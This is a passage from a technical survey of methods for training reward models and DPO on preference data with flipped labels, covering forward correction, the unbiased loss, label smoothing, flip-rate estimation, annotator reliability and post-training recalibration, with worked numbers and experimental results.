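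They justified the allowance on the grounds that people make mistakes at a constant rate, which does not fall to zero when one clip is far better than the other. Under the plain Bradley-Terry model, a contrary answer at a reward gap of 10 has a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so a single wrong click adds about 10 to the loss. With the allowance, no answer can add more than −log 0.05, or about 3.

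### The unbiased loss

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, correct the loss instead of the prediction. For symmetric noise, they replace ℓ(z) with

[(1 − ε)ℓ(z) − εℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2ε).

This works because the corrected loss, averaged over the flip, equals the loss on the clean label. If a pair has clean margin z, its recorded margin is z with probability 1 − ε and −z with probability ε. In the average, the ℓ(−z) terms cancel and the coefficients of ℓ(z) sum to [(1 − ε)² − ε²]/(1 − 2ε) = 1, which leaves ℓ(z). This holds for every reward model, so the model that minimises the expected loss on clean labels also minimises the expected corrected loss on recorded labels. In the running example, the minimiser is again 0.9.

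The multi-class version is Patrini and colleagues' "backward" correction, as *Learning from Noisy Labels with No Change to the Training Process* points out. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) applied the unbiased loss to preference data, calling it robust DPO, and showed that it applies equally to training reward models.

For the logistic loss, ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z, and the formula simplifies to

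log(1 + e^−z) − εz/(1 − 2ε).

The correction only adds a straight line that lowers the loss as the gap widens in the recorded direction. A straight line has no curvature, so the corrected loss stays convex, as Natarajan and colleagues prove. The hinge loss does not stay convex under the same correction. Lemire Paquin and colleagues' split of the logistic loss includes a −z/2 term, which flips shrink and the added line restores to full size.

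### Label smoothing

Label smoothing replaces a recorded win with a label of 1 − ε for the winner and ε for the loser. The loss is

(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z) = log(1 + e^−z) + εz.

Chowdhury and colleagues credit Mitchell (2023) with introducing this loss for DPO, under the name conservative DPO. The added line slopes the opposite way from the unbiased loss's, so it narrows gaps. On average, smoothing has the same effect as flipping a share ε of the labels. If the labels already contain flips, the model's target passes through the noise formula twice:

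p = ε + (1 − 2ε)η̃ = 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.74 = 0.644.

Flips thus shrink the probability toward 1/2, and smoothing shrinks it again. With smoothing, the error on clean labels is 2ε(1 − ε)(2η − 1). At a flip rate of 0.2, this is 1.6 times the logistic loss's error. The table gives the predictions of a freely fitted model at that rate.

| Loss | Formula | η = 0.9 | η = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + e^−z) | 0.74 | 0.56 |
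| Forward correction | −log(ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(z)) | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Unbiased | log(1 + e^−z) − εz/(1 − 2ε) | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Label smoothing | log(1 + e^−z) + εz | 0.644 | 0.536 |

The corrections and label smoothing also differ in how they order responses. In the earlier example with four responses and three comparisons, a flip rate of 0.1 wrongly put B above A. Either correction restores the true gaps of 5, 2.4 and 2.4, and therefore the right order. Smoothing error-free labels by 0.1 would put B above A, as flipping 10% of them did.

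Label smoothing and forward correction are easy to confuse because both mix a probability with one half. Smoothing applies the mix to the label, and forward correction applies it to the prediction. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for learning from simulated teachers' preferences, cites Christiano and colleagues (2017) as the work it follows, but it uses the 2017 numbers for smoothing, training on soft labels of 0.9y + 0.05. In its test, the simulated teacher always identifies the better clip but flips 10% of its answers, so 90% of recorded labels are correct. At the minimiser, forward correction with the 2017 numbers would raise the reward model's probability for the better clip from 0.90 to 0.94, while soft labels would lower it to 0.86.

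Lee and colleagues tested label smoothing on a simulated walking robot, with 500 comparisons and five runs, and found only marginal gains. They concluded that smoothing is not effective against corrupted labels. They did not test the original allowance, so the result is not evidence against it.

### Bias in the loss and bias in the minimiser

Chowdhury and colleagues also considered forward correction, and rejected it along with smoothing because both are biased. Both are biased in the sense that the loss's average value on flipped labels differs from the ordinary loss on clean labels. In the running example, the forward-corrected loss has a lowest average value of 0.573, compared with 0.325 for the logistic loss on clean labels, but both reach their lowest value at a gap of 2.20. Forward correction's bias therefore doesn't change what a freely fitted model learns, because that depends only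 on where the minimum is.

They add that flips change the log-odds of a preference, and that ideally the log-odds would be the same with and without flips. The recorded labels do have different log-odds, 1.05 here instead of 2.20, but forward correction accounts for the difference when it converts the gap into a prediction, so the gap itself stays at its clean value. The objection is decisive only against label smoothing, whose minimum moves away from that value.

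Unbiasedness is still the stronger property, as Patrini and colleagues note, because forward correction preserves only the minimiser. This matters when no available model fits every pair. Suppose people's preferences are 95% on one pair and 60% on another, and a model must give the first pair exactly twice the gap of the second. On clean labels, the logistic loss is lowest when the second pair's gap is 1.01. At a flip rate of 0.2, the unbiased loss also gives 1.01, while forward correction gives 0.92. Forward correction puts less weight on pairs with confident predictions, because flips obscure most of the information in those labels.

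This weighting is not obviously a fault, because forward correction is maximum likelihood for the recorded labels. If the Bradley-Terry model and the flip rate are both right, it makes the most efficient use of a large dataset. In Patrini and colleagues' experiments on images and text, forward correction generally beat backward correction.

### A wrong flip rate

Both corrections need the true rate, which developers have to estimate or guess. Write ε̂ for the rate that the loss assumes. A freely fitted model then learns

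p = (η̃ − ε̂)/(1 − 2ε̂),

which multiplies the clean probability's distance from one half by (1 − 2ε)/(1 − 2ε̂). The table shows the effect when the true rate is 0.2.

| Assumed rate | Either correction, η = 0.9 | Either correction, η = 0.6 | Smoothing, η = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.575 | 0.69 |
| 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
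| 0.30 | no finite solution | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Assuming too low a flip rate undoes only part of the shrinkage. With an assumed rate of 0.1, the model learns what the ordinary logistic loss would learn from labels with 12.5% flips. Its predictions are still too close to 50%, but less so than with no correction.

Assuming too high a rate is more dangerous. At an assumed rate of 0.3, the formula gives 1.1 for the pair with a clean probability of 0.9, which is not a valid probability. If the flip rate were 0.3, no response could win more than 70% of recorded comparisons, but the preferred response in this pair wins 74%. The best gap is then infinite under both corrections. As the gap grows, the forward-corrected loss levels off at 0.577 and its gradient fades, so training would stop at some large gap. The unbiased loss has no lower bound and keeps falling by about 0.1 for each unit of gap. With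 these rates, every pair with a clean probability above 0.83 has this problem.

Plausible flip rates vary enough for this to matter. Liang and colleagues cite studies that estimate preference noise at between 20% and 40%. For a pair with a recorded frequency of 0.74, an assumed rate of 20% gives a corrected probability of 0.9, and any rate above 26% gives no finite solution.

The order of responses can be even more sensitive to the assumed flip rate. In the four-response example, where the true rate is 10%, if the assumed rate is below about 9.85%, B overtakes A, and if it is above about 10.5%, A's lead over D becomes infinite. This example is extreme because the ranking of A and B depends on the exact odds in a very lopsided comparison.

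A single assumed flip rate can also be wrong for particular pairs even when it matches the average. *RE-PO*, a later framework for training on preferences, observes that labels are not equally reliable, partly because annotators differ in expertise and effort. If half of the annotators flip 10% of their labels and half flip 30%, and each pair goes to a random annotator, the recorded frequency is the same as at a uniform 20%, and the corrections still recover η. But if the careless annotators label particular kinds of pairs, the corrections no longer recover it. For η = 0.9, an assumed rate of 0.2 then gives 0.77 on the pairs with 30% flips and no finite solution on those with 10%.

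### Fitting a single label

The guarantees so far concern averages over many labels for each pair, but most preference datasets have only one label per pair. On a single label, the unbiased loss falls without limit as the margin in favour of that label grows, even when the assumed flip rate is correct. With ε = 0.2, the loss is about −3.3 at a margin of 10 and −6.7 at a margin of 20. When a pair has many labels, the contrary ones penalise a large margin and keep the average loss bounded below. If a pair's only label is wrong, a network flexible enough to fit that pair separately can keep lowering its training loss by increasing the margin in favour of the wrong response.

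A few more labels per pair would not be enough. If every pair like the running example had five labels, about 22% of those pairs would be unanimous, and the loss on them would have no lower bound. Another 41% would split four to one, which the correction converts to a probability of exactly 1.

The next table shows how strongly one label pushes the gap in its own direction under each loss, with an assumed flip rate of 0.2. At a margin of −5, the model confidently contradicts the label, and at 5 it confidently agrees.

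| Loss | Margin −5 | Margin 0 | Margin 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Forward correction | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Unbiased | 1.33 | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| Label smoothing | 0.79 | 0.30 | −0.19 |

The push of the unbiased loss never drops below ε/(1 − 2ε), here 0.33. Chowdhury and colleagues present its larger gradients as an advantage. Flipped labels move the model further in the wrong direction, but the more numerous correct labels also move it further in the right direction, so on average it learns faster. This argument works as long as both kinds of label act on the same parameters, but fails once the network can fit each pair separately.

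They also calculate the variance that flips add to the loss. For the logistic loss, this variance is ε(1 − ε)z²/(1 − 2ε)², which grows with the square of the margin. At the correct gap in the running example, the standard deviation for one label is about 1.5, several times the average clean loss of 0.325. Chowdhury and colleagues bound the variance by assuming bounded model outputs, which also rules out the runaway gaps. In practice, a reward model needs a limit of this kind, such as a cap on rewards or early stopping.

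Patrini and colleagues also suggest mixing the noise matrix with the identity before inverting it if the correction is numerically unstable. With two classes, this is the same as assuming a lower flip rate, so it makes the correction more stable but leaves the model somewhat underconfident.

Forward correction, by contrast, has a gradient near zero on labels that the model confidently contradicts, much like the sigmoid loss. As the assumed flip rate approaches one half, it becomes the sigmoid loss, apart from scale and a constant. Its drawback is that it is not convex. It can also still overfit, because the loss on any single label is lowest at an infinite margin.

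*Label Noise* (2023) proposes to remedy this by putting a lower bound on the training loss, based on the minimum expected loss that the noise allows. At a flip rate of 0.2, the expected forward-corrected loss is at least 0.50, even if every clean preference is certain, but a network that fits every recorded label can reach a training loss of 0.22. A training loss below 0.50 is therefore a sign that the network is fitting errors.

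### How many labels a correction needs

Chowdhury and colleagues prove that robust DPO estimates the parameters of the best language model with an error of order

(1/(1 − 2ε)) √(d/n),

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of comparisons. By this bound, the number of labels needed for a given error grows by the same factor as for closely matched pairs, 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 2.8 at a flip rate of 0.2 and 25 at 0.4.

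The theorem assumes that clean preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the flip rate is known and below one half. The parameters must be bounded, and the responses in the dataset must vary in every direction the model's features can represent. The simple form of the bound also requires a log-linear model, in which only the last layer is trained. For a general neural network, the bound has an extra term that does not vanish as the dataset grows. Even without that term, the bound would be of little use for a network with all its weights trained, because √(d/n) is about 200 with 7 billion parameters and the 160,800 pairs of HH-RLHF.

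Natarajan and colleagues' earlier guarantee has a similar limit. It bounds the excess loss on clean labels by a multiple of the model class's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can fit random labels. A class of networks that can memorise any labelling has high complexity, so the bound is too loose to be useful.

The factor 1/(1 − 2ε)² compares two upper bounds, and for lopsided pairs the real cost is higher. For one freely fitted pair with many labels, the standard large-sample calculation gives the number of flipped labels worth one clean label as

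η̃(1 − η̃) / [(1 − 2ε)² η(1 − η)].

At a flip rate of 0.2, this is 2.8 for an even pair, 5.9 at η = 0.9 and 46 at η = 0.99. The values are the same for both corrections because they produce identical estimates in this setting. Corrected probabilities near 0 or 1 are therefore very imprecise even when the assumed flip rate is correct.

Training on noisy preferences can require extra labels even when the loss is uncorrected. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) studies DPO and two relatives with squared and hinge losses, all uncorrected, after a limited number of training steps. When preferred and rejected examples are hard to separate, the number of samples needed to keep errors rare also grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)², up to logarithmic factors, where ε is the flip rate. When the two groups form tight, well-separated clusters in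 the network's internal representation, the error stays close to zero until the flip rate is nearly one half.

Im and Li tested this with Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of Anthropic's evaluation questions. Accuracy held up at higher flip rates on questions about willingness to make acausal trades, where the separation was 18.3, than on questions about removing safety precautions, where it was 5.1. They suggest measuring separation before training to decide whether a dataset needs a robust method. Their theory covers only accuracy, so good separation does not prevent probabilities from shrinking towards η̃.

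### Tests of robust DPO

In their most controlled experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues had GPT-2-large write four continuations of the opening words of each film review, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They kept pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1, labelled the continuation with the higher reward as preferred, and then flipped each label with probability 0.4. They trained models directly with DPO, and also trained reward models for use with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The table gives the average true reward of the reviews written by the trained models.

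| Labels and loss | DPO | Reward model with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, logistic | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 40% flipped, logistic | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 40% flipped, smoothing | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 40% flipped, unbiased | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The unbiased loss performs best with both DPO and a reward model. Smoothing did worse than no correction with DPO but better with a reward model, possibly because the gap in DPO determines how far the language model moves from its starting point. When one response is certain to be better and 40% of labels are flipped, the logistic loss is minimised at a gap of 0.41 and the smoothed loss at only 0.08. A reward model with narrow gaps can still rank responses well, and smoothing may have kept it from memorising flipped labels.

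Every clean label in this experiment follows the classifier, so the true preference probabilities are all 0 or 1. A loss that pushes predictions towards certainty cannot be overconfident here, which favours the unbiased loss, whose main weakness is overconfidence.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the methods on real preferences from HH-RLHF without adding flips. They trained robust DPO with assumed rates from 0.1 to 0.4, found the best accuracy on held-out labels at 0.1, and used the same rate for smoothing. Robust DPO improved the win rate of Llama-2-7B over its starting point by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for ordinary DPO and 39.2% for smoothing. With GPT-2-large, the figures were 24.3%, 22.2% and 18.3%. Smoothing may have been at a slight disadvantage because they tuned the rate for robust DPO.

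Natarajan and colleagues also tuned the flip rate by cross-validation. The rate that gives the best accuracy may not be the true one, because accuracy ignores the size of the gaps. None of these experiments measured calibration.

### Smoothing an overconfident network

Smoothing looks harmful in theory because the analysis assumes the model has learned η̃, but a network that memorises individual labels becomes almost certain of every recorded winner. With smoothing at 0.2, the loss on a single label is lowest at a margin of 1.39, which corresponds to a probability of 0.8, and larger margins increase the loss.

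On training pairs like the running example, the recorded winner is the true favourite 74% of the time. It would therefore win a fresh, error-free comparison with probability 0.74 × 0.9 + 0.26 × 0.1, which is 0.69. A network that memorises its training labels is overconfident by 0.31 with ordinary labels and by 0.11 with smoothed ones. The best amount of smoothing for this network would be 0.31, which is more than the flip rate because people's real disagreements also make single labels unreliable. With smoothing, the network still ranks the wrongly labelled pairs the wrong way round, but with less confidence.

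Experiments with reward models fit this account. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF in different random orders and measured preference strength by the average gap between the models' scores for the chosen and rejected responses. When they trained a new model on only the strongest tenth of the pairs, the training loss quickly fell to zero while the validation loss rose. Soft labels kept the training loss above zero and clearly improved validation performance. They interpret this as the model learning more general features instead of surface patterns.

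These strong pairs probably contain few wrong labels, since GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the labels on the 500 strongest pairs in the validation set. So smoothing helped there by restraining the network, not by matching a high flip rate.

About a quarter of the training pairs had a negative average gap, meaning that the ten models on average scored the rejected response above the preferred one. GPT-4's judgments matched only 16.4% of the labels on the 500 validation pairs with the lowest average gaps. Wang and colleagues tried smoothing the labels of pairs with a negative gap and, separately, reversing labels that looked wrong. They combined smoothing with a loss term that requires wider gaps for stronger preferences. The resulting reward model was more stable across validation sets than the ordinary one, which peaked on the original validation set at around 4,500 steps and then declined.

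Wang and colleagues say both methods depend on developers identifying the noisy pairs accurately. If GPT-4 is right about the weakest pairs, about 84% of them are mislabelled. Reversing the labels would correct most of these pairs, while smoothing by less than one half would still pull the model towards the wrong response on them.

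## Unknown flip rates: estimation and recalibration

Forward correction and the unbiased loss both need the flip rate, but it cannot be estimated from the recorded labels alone. If 74% of the recorded labels for a pair favour one response, the clean probability could be 0.74 with no errors, 0.8 with a flip rate of 0.1, or 0.9 with a flip rate of 0.2. Any flip rate from 0 to 0.26 fits. Collecting more labels would make the 0.74 estimate more precise but would not determine the flip rate.

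A whole dataset also puts an upper limit on the flip rate. If labels flip symmetrically at rate ε, each response in a pair is recorded as the winner at least a share ε of the time, so no model can predict more than 1 − ε of the recorded labels correctly. If a model gets 72% of held-out recorded labels right, the flip rate is therefore at most 28%. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) calls this partial identifiability and resolves it by assumption, choosing the "cleanest" probabilities that fit the data. With symmetric flips, this means choosing the largest flip rate the data allow, which is correct only if the winner of at least one pair is certain.

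Tuning the rate on held-out recorded labels has the same problem. A freely fitted model with forward correction reproduces the recorded 0.74 whether it assumes a rate of 0, 0.1 or 0.2, so all three settings get the same held-out loss. In practice the losses differ, because data are limited and rewards cannot fit every pair, but the setting with the lowest loss may be the one where the model memorises least.

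### Pairs with a known answer

If everyone prefers the first response, η is 1 and η̃ is 1 − ε, so the share of labels against that response is the flip rate. Researchers call such items anchor points. When the anchor points are unknown, researchers often train a model on the recorded labels and use the items with the most extreme predictions instead. *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) points out that the resulting estimate of the flip rate does not converge to the true rate if the dataset has no anchor points.

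If the most one-sided pair has η = 0.95 and the flip rate is 0.2, 77% of its recorded labels favour the better response, so the shortcut estimates a flip rate of 0.23. Correcting the running example with that rate gives 0.94 instead of 0.9. An overconfident network makes the estimate too low. If it has memorised its labels and predicts 0.98 for some pair, the estimated flip rate is only 0.02.

Developers can estimate the flip rate without a search by planting control pairs, such as a good answer next to an answer to some other question. At a flip rate of 0.2, 400 labels on such pairs give a standard error of 2 percentage points. But annotators probably make fewer mistakes on obvious pairs, so the estimate may be too low for the rest of the dataset.

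Evenly matched pairs are less useful because they reveal only the difference between the two flip rates. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Noise Using Local Maximum Likelihood* (2023) uses anchor points at η = ½, where the recorded frequency is (1 − ε₊ + ε₋)/2. With ε₊ = 0 and ε₋ = 0.2, for example, the frequency is 0.6. If the two rates are equal, it is one half whatever their value.

### Using the Bradley-Terry model

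The Bradley-Terry model provides another way to estimate the flip rate, because reward gaps inferred from preference frequencies add up only when the labels are clean. Suppose X's true reward is 2 above Y's, and Y's is 2 above Z's. At a flip rate of 0.1, the recorded log-odds are 1.42 for each of these pairs, which sum to 2.83, but only 2.05 for X against Z. The recorded frequencies for the three pairs are enough to solve for the two gaps and the flip rate. The table shows the gaps after correcting the frequencies with different assumed rates.

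| Assumed flip rate | Each step | Sum of both steps | X to Z directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.42 | 2.83 | 2.05 |
| 0.05 | 1.65 | 3.29 | 2.56 |
| 0.10 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.11 | 2.10 | 4.19 | 5.17 |

The last two columns agree only at the true flip rate. The method needs wide gaps and many labels. If the recorded frequency for X over Z were 0.875 instead of 0.886, the estimate would rise from 10% to about 11.5%, and an error of that size is typical with 1,000 labels on the pair. When the gaps are narrow, the mismatch between the columns is far too small to measure this way.

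A more serious problem is that anything else that compresses wide gaps looks like label flips. Suppose half of the annotators perceive each step as a gap of 3 and the other half as a gap of 1. Everyone agrees on the order and nobody makes a recording error, yet the calculation gives a flip rate of about 4%. Real flips can also go undetected. If annotators' biases follow a normal distribution instead of a logistic one, with steps of 1 in utility, a real flip rate of 2% almost exactly cancels the difference in shape, and the data look like error-free Bradley-Terry preferences.

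Some explanations of the same votes cannot be told apart with any amount of comparison data. If 10% of people have exactly the opposite tastes to everyone else, the pooled votes have the same distribution as if everyone shared the same tastes and 10% of votes were flipped at random. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that the scores of two groups can generically be recovered from their pooled votes if there are at least five items. "Generically" allows exceptions on a set of zero volume, and exactly opposite scores form such a set, so the theorem does not settle this case. Even if both sets of scores could be recovered, the votes would not show whether the smaller share came from people with opposite tastes or from errors.

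Ordinary preference data have one label per pair, so estimating the flip rate requires pooling many pairs through a reward model. As the gap between the two predicted rewards widens, the share of labels that contradict the model should fall to zero if no labels are flipped, and level off at ε if a fraction ε are. Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026), in *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, applied this to experts' comparisons of crystals' electronic band structures. They trained a reward network on four fifths of the comparisons, estimated the flip rate and the scale of the gaps on the remaining fifth, and repeated this with each fifth held out in turn. Held-out data matter here because the network fitted its training comparisons almost perfectly, so an estimate from those comparisons would have been too low. They estimated that about 5% of 3,504 labels were reversed.

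They also checked the estimator by reversing 0% to 20% of computed labels. When they replaced the reward gaps with a rough substitute, computed from the denoising errors of a diffusion model that generates crystals, the estimated rate was 18 to 21 percentage points too high at every flip rate. A confident model that is wrong about a pair produces the same evidence as a flipped label, so this kind of estimate also includes the reward model's own mistakes.

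### Comparing annotators

Datasets that record who gave each label show which annotators are less reliable than others. Suppose two annotators label random samples of similar pairs, and the better response wins 74% of one annotator's labels and 82% of the other's. These percentages fit η = 0.9 with flip rates of 0.2 and 0.1, but they fit η = 0.82 with flip rates of 0.125 and 0 equally well. The comparison determines the ratio of the two annotators' values of 1 − 2ε, but not the values themselves.

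Repeated labels on the same pair can determine the flip rate if each pair has a single right answer that every annotator is trying to report, because errors are then the only source of disagreement. Two annotators who each flip 20% of their labels agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs, so the flip rate can be calculated from how often they agree. For unequal flip rates that vary between items, *InstanT* (2023) restates a theorem that three informative labels per item are necessary and sufficient to identify the rates. A binary label is informative if its two flip rates do not add up to 1. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) notes that the theorem requires this condition to hold for every annotator on every item.

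If people have different preferences, however, each vote has its own clean label, so votes on one pair can only be used to estimate η̃, no matter how many there are.

*RE-PO* estimates annotators' reliability while it trains the preference model. Let q be the probability that an annotator's recorded label is correct (one minus that annotator's flip rate), and let p be the model's probability for the recorded winner. The algorithm cycles through three steps.

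1. For each label, it computes the probability that the label is correct, w = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).
2. It updates the model with the loss −w log p − (1 − w) log(1 − p), which treats the label as correct with weight w and as reversed with weight 1 − w.
3. It sets each annotator's q to the average w of that annotator's labels. In practice it works on small batches and moves q a tenth of the way towards the batch average.

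In the running example, suppose the model predicts 0.9 and q is 0.8. A label for the favourite gets w = 0.97 and a label against it gets w = 0.31, which is right because 8 of the 26 contrary labels are genuine. The average w is 0.8 and the average target for the model is 0.9, so neither estimate changes. The estimates also stay the same if the model predicts 0.8 with q = 0.9, or 0.74 with q = 1. When the model can fit each pair freely, the algorithm can stop at any combination that matches the recorded frequency.

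The theorem in *RE-PO* avoids this problem by assuming that the model's probabilities already equal the true ones. It also assumes that data is unlimited and that the probabilities are not all one half. Under these conditions, repeating the third step makes q converge to the annotator's true reliability from any starting value strictly between 0 and 1. The proof shows that the true reliability is a stationary point of the expected log-likelihood of the annotator's labels, and that this function is strictly concave in q, so it has no other stationary point.

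The theorem shows how to find the flip rate from the clean probabilities, but the aim is usually to find the clean probabilities from the flip rate. If the model has learned the noisy probability of 0.74 instead of the clean probability, the same updates take q to 1, which implies that there are no label errors. If the model overconfidently predicts 0.95, the updates take q to 0.77.

The preference data in the main experiments, built on UltraFeedback prompts, do not identify annotators, so *RE-PO* treated all labels as coming from one annotator. The probability of a recorded label is then (1 − q) + (2q − 1)p, which is forward correction with a flip rate learned during training. The table shows length-adjusted win rates (in %) on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares responses with reference answers.

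| Training loss | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5 | 40.8 |
| DPO with label smoothing | 29.7 | 41.3 |
| Unbiased loss | 28.1 | 37.3 |
| DPO with *RE-PO* | 35.5 | 44.1 |

*RE-PO* also improved three other preference losses on both models, although label smoothing beat it in two of the eight combinations of loss and model. The 7-point gain for Mistral depends on starting q at 0.9. Starting at 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99 gave win rates of about 31%, a gain of 2 to 3 points. These comparisons used the same benchmark as the headline result.

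MultiPref does identify its annotators, 227 of whom appear in the training data. On this dataset, *RE-PO* raised the win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama. Most estimated reliabilities were close to 1, with a tail of lower values. Raising the starting value from 0.80 to 0.99 moved the main peak closer to 1 but left the tail in place, as one would expect if the labels are more informative about annotators' relative reliability than about its overall level.

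In a controlled test, the researchers flipped labels on some UltraFeedback pairs and counted a label as correct if it matched GPT-4o's. The estimated reliabilities closely tracked the true ones. GPT-4o gave each pair a single answer, so every clean preference was certain. This is the easiest case for estimating a flip rate. None of the experiments measured ranking accuracy or the calibration of preference probabilities.

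### A small set of clean labels

Clean labels give a direct estimate of the flip rate. For example, if a model calibrated to recorded labels predicts 0.74 for a set of pairs, a frequency of 0.9 in the clean labels for those pairs implies a flip rate of 0.2. One hundred clean labels on such pairs would give that estimate a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so estimating a single rate takes very little clean data. Estimating rates that vary from one response to the next takes much more data, or strong assumptions about which responses are alike.

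Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) address this harder case in *CleanRM*. They state that such rates generally cannot be identified from noisy feedback alone, and they set aside 5% of the training data as clean. Their reward models score responses individually rather than in pairs, using binary good-or-bad labels, as with likes and clicks.

CleanRM first trains a network to predict two flip rates for each response, μ for good responses recorded as bad and ν for the reverse. It uses these rates to estimate the true label from the recorded label r as (r − ν)/(1 − μ − ν). It then adjusts the rates so that the responses, paired with their estimated labels, resemble the clean examples. It measures resemblance by optimal transport, the smallest total difference in texts and labels over all ways of matching one set of examples to the other. Finally, it trains the reward model with the unbiased loss,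 using each response's own rates.

The paper proves that the estimated flip rates converge to the true ones under certain conditions, but the proof does not quite cover the algorithm. The proof uses averages over many recorded labels with the same true label, and correcting the labels with the right flip rates makes these averages equal the true label. The algorithm, however, has to match the individual corrected labels, which differ from the true label even when the rates are right. If both rates are 0.2, for example, a recorded 1 becomes 1.33 and a recorded 0 becomes −0.33.

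Pan and colleagues tested CleanRM on three datasets. They converted ratings into binary labels (good or bad) and flipped some of the training labels at rates that depended on the response. The table gives the mean squared error on clean test labels, which is the Brier score if the model's output is read as a probability.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.107 | 0.122 | 0.086 |
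| Unbiased loss, one flip rate for all | 0.081 | 0.114 | 0.077 |
| Forward correction, rates per response | 0.069 | 0.110 | 0.066 |
| CleanRM | 0.059 | 0.102 | 0.049 |

Using separate flip rates for each response helped on all three datasets, though the test was designed so that the flips varied. The unbiased loss beat forward correction, the reverse of what Patrini and colleagues generally found on images and text. On UltraFeedback, most of the benefit of clean data came from the first 60% of the clean set, or about 3% of the training data.

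Unlike win rates, these figures measure probabilities, but a Brier score mixes calibration with the ability to tell good responses from bad. On HelpSteer, the uncorrected model scored worse than always predicting the average label. The scores there imply that only about a tenth of the test labels belong to the rarer class, so label flips could have caused this failure by pulling predictions towards one half, without changing the ranking. Pan and colleagues report neither expected calibration error nor ranking accuracy, so readers cannot separate the two effects.

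### Dropping suspect labels

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents SelectiveRM, a method that needs no clean labels. SelectiveRM matches recorded labels with the reward model's predictions for similar responses and leaves the worst matches out of training. The share left out is set to the noise rate estimated by Cleanlab, a software library that flags labels likely to be wrong.

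Cleanlab flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer and 6.1% in UltraFeedback, but 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, another set of human preferences. The HH-RLHF figure is a doubtful estimate of the flip rate. It covers 321,600 samples, exactly twice the number of training pairs, so each response seems to have had its own label. A mediocre response then counts as good if it beat a worse one, and a model given only one of the two responses cannot predict this. A reward model that compares both responses and correctly predicts more than 61% of held-out labels would rule out a flip rate of 39%.

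With 20% of the labels flipped, SelectiveRM reduced the mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF. It also beat forward correction on all three. In CleanRM's later comparison, it came second or third among some twenty alternatives, behind CleanRM. Like CleanRM's tests, these scored single responses and did not measure ranking accuracy or calibration error separately.

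Like *ROPO*'s filter, this method removes genuine minority preferences. The tests could not show this harm because each clean label depended on whether a rating was above or below a threshold, so each response had one right answer.

### Recalibrating after training

Developers can also train with the ordinary logistic loss and correct the probabilities afterwards. If the model can fit each pair freely, its prediction p equals η̃, and the exact repair is

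η = (p − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

The repair also works under the weaker condition that the model is calibrated only to recorded labels, so that among pairs given 0.74, 74% of recorded labels favour the first response. With a constant flip rate of 0.2, the average clean probability in that group is (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.9, even if individual pairs differ. The corrected model is therefore calibrated to clean labels.

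A network that has memorised its labels needs recalibration before the formula above can be applied, because its predictions match the probabilities of neither the true nor the recorded labels. The usual remedy is temperature scaling, which divides every reward gap by one number T chosen on held-out data. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026), for example, fits a separate temperature for each reward model on 11,026 pairs and evaluates the result on 11,535 others. But held-out recorded labels contain flips too, so temperature scaling can at best calibrate the model to η̃. If a model already predicts η̃, the best temperature on recorded labels is 1, which leaves its predictions unchanged. The formula is then still needed to correct for the flips.

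Temperature scaling on clean labels could in principle do both jobs, but no single temperature reverses the flips exactly. The table shows the factor by which each gap must grow at a flip rate of 0.2, and the result of doubling every gap.

| True η | Learned η̃ | Factor needed | Prediction with doubled gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 1.7 | 0.62 |
| 0.70 | 0.62 | 1.7 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 2.1 | 0.89 |
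| 0.99 | 0.79 | 3.4 | 0.94 |

Doubling the gaps is a good approximation for moderately one-sided pairs but fails for near-certain ones. The learned odds never exceed 4 to 1, and doubling a gap squares the odds, so predictions can't go above 16 to 1, or about 0.94.

Isotonic regression is more flexible. It fits a non-decreasing step function by merging neighbouring groups of predictions until their observed frequencies are in order (*Know What You Don't Know*, 2025). It can therefore learn the curve that flips produce even when ε is unknown, provided the labels used to fit it are clean. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that isotonic regression needs more validation data than methods that fit a single sigmoid, and that one global fit cannot capture differences in the right conversion between kinds of prompts, such as coding and creative writing.

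None of these methods changes which response in a pair has the higher reward. B therefore stays wrongly ahead of A in the earlier example with four responses and three comparisons.

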